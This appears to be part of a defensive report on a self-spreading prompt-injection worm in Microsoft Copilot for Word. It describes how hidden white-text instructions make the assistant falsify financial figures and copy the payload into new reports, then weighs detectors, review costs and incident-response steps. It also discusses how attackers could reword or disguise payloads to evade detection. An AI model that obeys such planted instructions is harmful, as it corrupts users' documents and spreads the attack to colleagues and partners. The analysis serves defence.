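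A detector that catches worms by measuring how similar an email is to its sources would need changes to work in Word. A copied payload makes up a large part of a short email, but in a twenty-page report it would hardly affect a similarity score for the whole text. The detector would have to compare the report with its sources passage by passage and flag any long match.

People also have good reasons to reuse text from source documents. Lawyers reuse standard clauses, and an employee who asks Copilot to update last quarter's report wants most of the wording to stay the same. The false positive rate would therefore probably be higher for office documents than it was in the email test. Ignoring text in quotation marks would avoid some false alarms, but an attacker could put the payload in quotation marks.

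The detector could also miss a worm whose payload orders the assistant to reword each copy, since little of the text would match. METEOR tolerates small changes, but Cohen and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector, and they say it makes an attack harder but not impossible. Rewording may weaken the payload as it spreads, as it did in the *AgentWorm* experiment. But Zha and Wang selected payloads that would still work after a model had paraphrased them, so a patient attacker could probably find one.

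Hidden formatting is a better sign of an attack than copying. In the demonstration, Copilot had to make the new text white, and ordinary software carries out such formatting commands. That software could block text that matches its background colour or uses the Hidden font effect. It could also apply the document's normal styles to everything the assistant writes. Few people ask an assistant for invisible text, so false alarms should be rare.

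With this rule, the employee might have noticed Måløy's payload and deleted it. An attacker could respond by disguising the payload as a normal note about sources. Writing a note that the model acts on and no reader suspects is harder than writing one that only has to work on the model.

None of these checks repairs the figures. For that, the software could list every number in the new document that doesn't appear in any source. In the first hop, it would flag revenue of $24 million, because the accounts show $48 million. It would also flag correct totals and percentages that Copilot had calculated. In the second hop, it could miss the error if the colleague used both the accounts and the infected quarterly report, because $24 million would appear in one of the sources. The check should therefore compare financial figures only with the accounts.

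### Human review and the time it takes

Måløy also advises reviewing any attached document before Copilot uses it, and reviewing what Copilot has written before reusing or sharing it. He says that nothing customers can do fully solves the problem.

Microsoft gave customers similar advice in July. But in its article on data-flow control, it says that asking people to approve an agent's important actions "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and removes the independence that makes agents useful. The same objection applies to checking reports, because someone who has checked fifty and found nothing wrong will probably check the next one less carefully.

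The guidance doesn't specify how long the checks take. Suppose Copilot saves an employee an hour on a report that contains 40 figures and uses a 60-page market analysis.

| Check | Time | Share of the hour saved | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste the source into a plain-text editor and look for odd passages | 5 minutes | 8% | White or tiny text |
| Read the whole source, at a page a minute | 60 minutes | 100% | Visible instructions too |
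| Compare 5 figures with the accounts | 2.5 minutes | 4% | A change to all the figures |
| Compare all 40 figures with the accounts | 20 minutes | 33% | A change to any figure |

Reading every source in full leaves little reason to use the assistant. Comparing the report's figures with the sources is a better use of time, and it also catches the model's ordinary mistakes. Checking five figures is enough to expose a worm that halves every figure, but if a worm changed only one figure in the report, five random checks would find it 12.5% of the time. It makes sense to check every figure in a report to the board and a handful in a routine memo.

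Smith also recommends checking names, dates, conclusions and links.

Tracked changes help when Copilot edits an existing report, because the employee can see and reject a change such as $48 million to $24 million. Word also normally shows tracked insertions in a reviewer's colour, so a payload in white text should become visible, although there is no published test of this with the worm. Tracked changes don't help when Copilot writes a report from scratch, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

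The best time for a careful review is just before the employee shares the report. If the report carries the worm, only one person has an infected document until then, but once it is shared, anyone who drafts from it can create another.

### After a suspected infection

Smith advises pausing the sharing of affected files and keeping copies of them as evidence. Deleting the white text immediately would destroy the best clue for finding other files that carry the worm.

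Microsoft 365 keeps an audit log that can help trace a worm's spread. According to Microsoft, the log lists the files Copilot accessed and records for each one whether the system detected a prompt injection. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that Microsoft's guide for investigators recommends using such lists to work out how far an incident reached. The log doesn't contain the full text of requests and responses, which investigators have to look up in separate tools such as Purview eDiscovery.

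For a document worm, an investigation could proceed like this:

1. Move the known carriers to a place that Copilot doesn't search, and tell staff not to use other copies.
2. Find every occasion in the audit log when Copilot read a carrier. The users and times, together with the version history of their files, should show which documents they were working on.
3. Check those documents for the payload and repeat step 2 for each new carrier.
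4. Search the text of all the company's files for distinctive phrases from the payload. This can find copies that people made in Word without Copilot, which would not appear in step 2. It will miss reworded copies.
5. Compare the figures in all affected documents with the accounts, including documents that no longer contain the payload. Restore a good version where one exists.
6. Warn any partners who received the files.

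The detection flag can confirm an infection but can't rule one out. If a payload got past Microsoft's filters, the log would presumably show no detection, just as it would for a harmless file.

Smith also advises keeping a record of who sent the original file and scanning it for conventional malware. If the original came from a compromised website, as in Måløy's example, the company should tell the site's owner too, since other visitors may have downloaded the same file.

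### The defences compared

Only Microsoft's two mitigations have a published test against Måløy's worm. The other answers about what a defence would stop are inferences.

| Defence | Would it have stopped the demonstrated chain? | Would it stop a reworded or visible payload? | What does it cost? | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping outside files away from Copilot | Only if the employee had distrusted the market analysis; not after the first hop | The same, whatever the wording | Less material for drafts | Yes |
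| Passing on only visible text | Yes | Reworded: yes, if hidden. Visible: no | Processing time; some useful comments and image descriptions | Not announced for Word |
| Microsoft's filter and model updates | The original wording, yes | No: Måløy got reworded payloads to work after both | Little for the user | Yes |
| Data-flow control | It would have protected the figures at the first hop; later hops only if labels stayed with the file | The same, but text taken from a source could still be false or contain the payload | Fewer completed tasks (50% against 84% in the FIDES test); extra model calls | Experimental, for developers; not announced for Word |
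| Detecting copied passages | Probably, if it compared passages and the user heeded the warning | Visible: probably. Paraphrased: often not | False alarms, at least one per 66 harmless emails in the Morris II test | Research prototype for email |
| Blocking hidden formatting in new text | It would have exposed the copy but left the figures wrong | Reworded: exposes it. Visible: no | Very little | Not announced for Word |
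| Comparing figures with the accounts | It would have caught the wrong figures, but not the hidden copy | The same | A third of the time saved, in the example above | Yes |
| Turning Copilot off for everyone | Yes | Yes | All the time saved | Yes |
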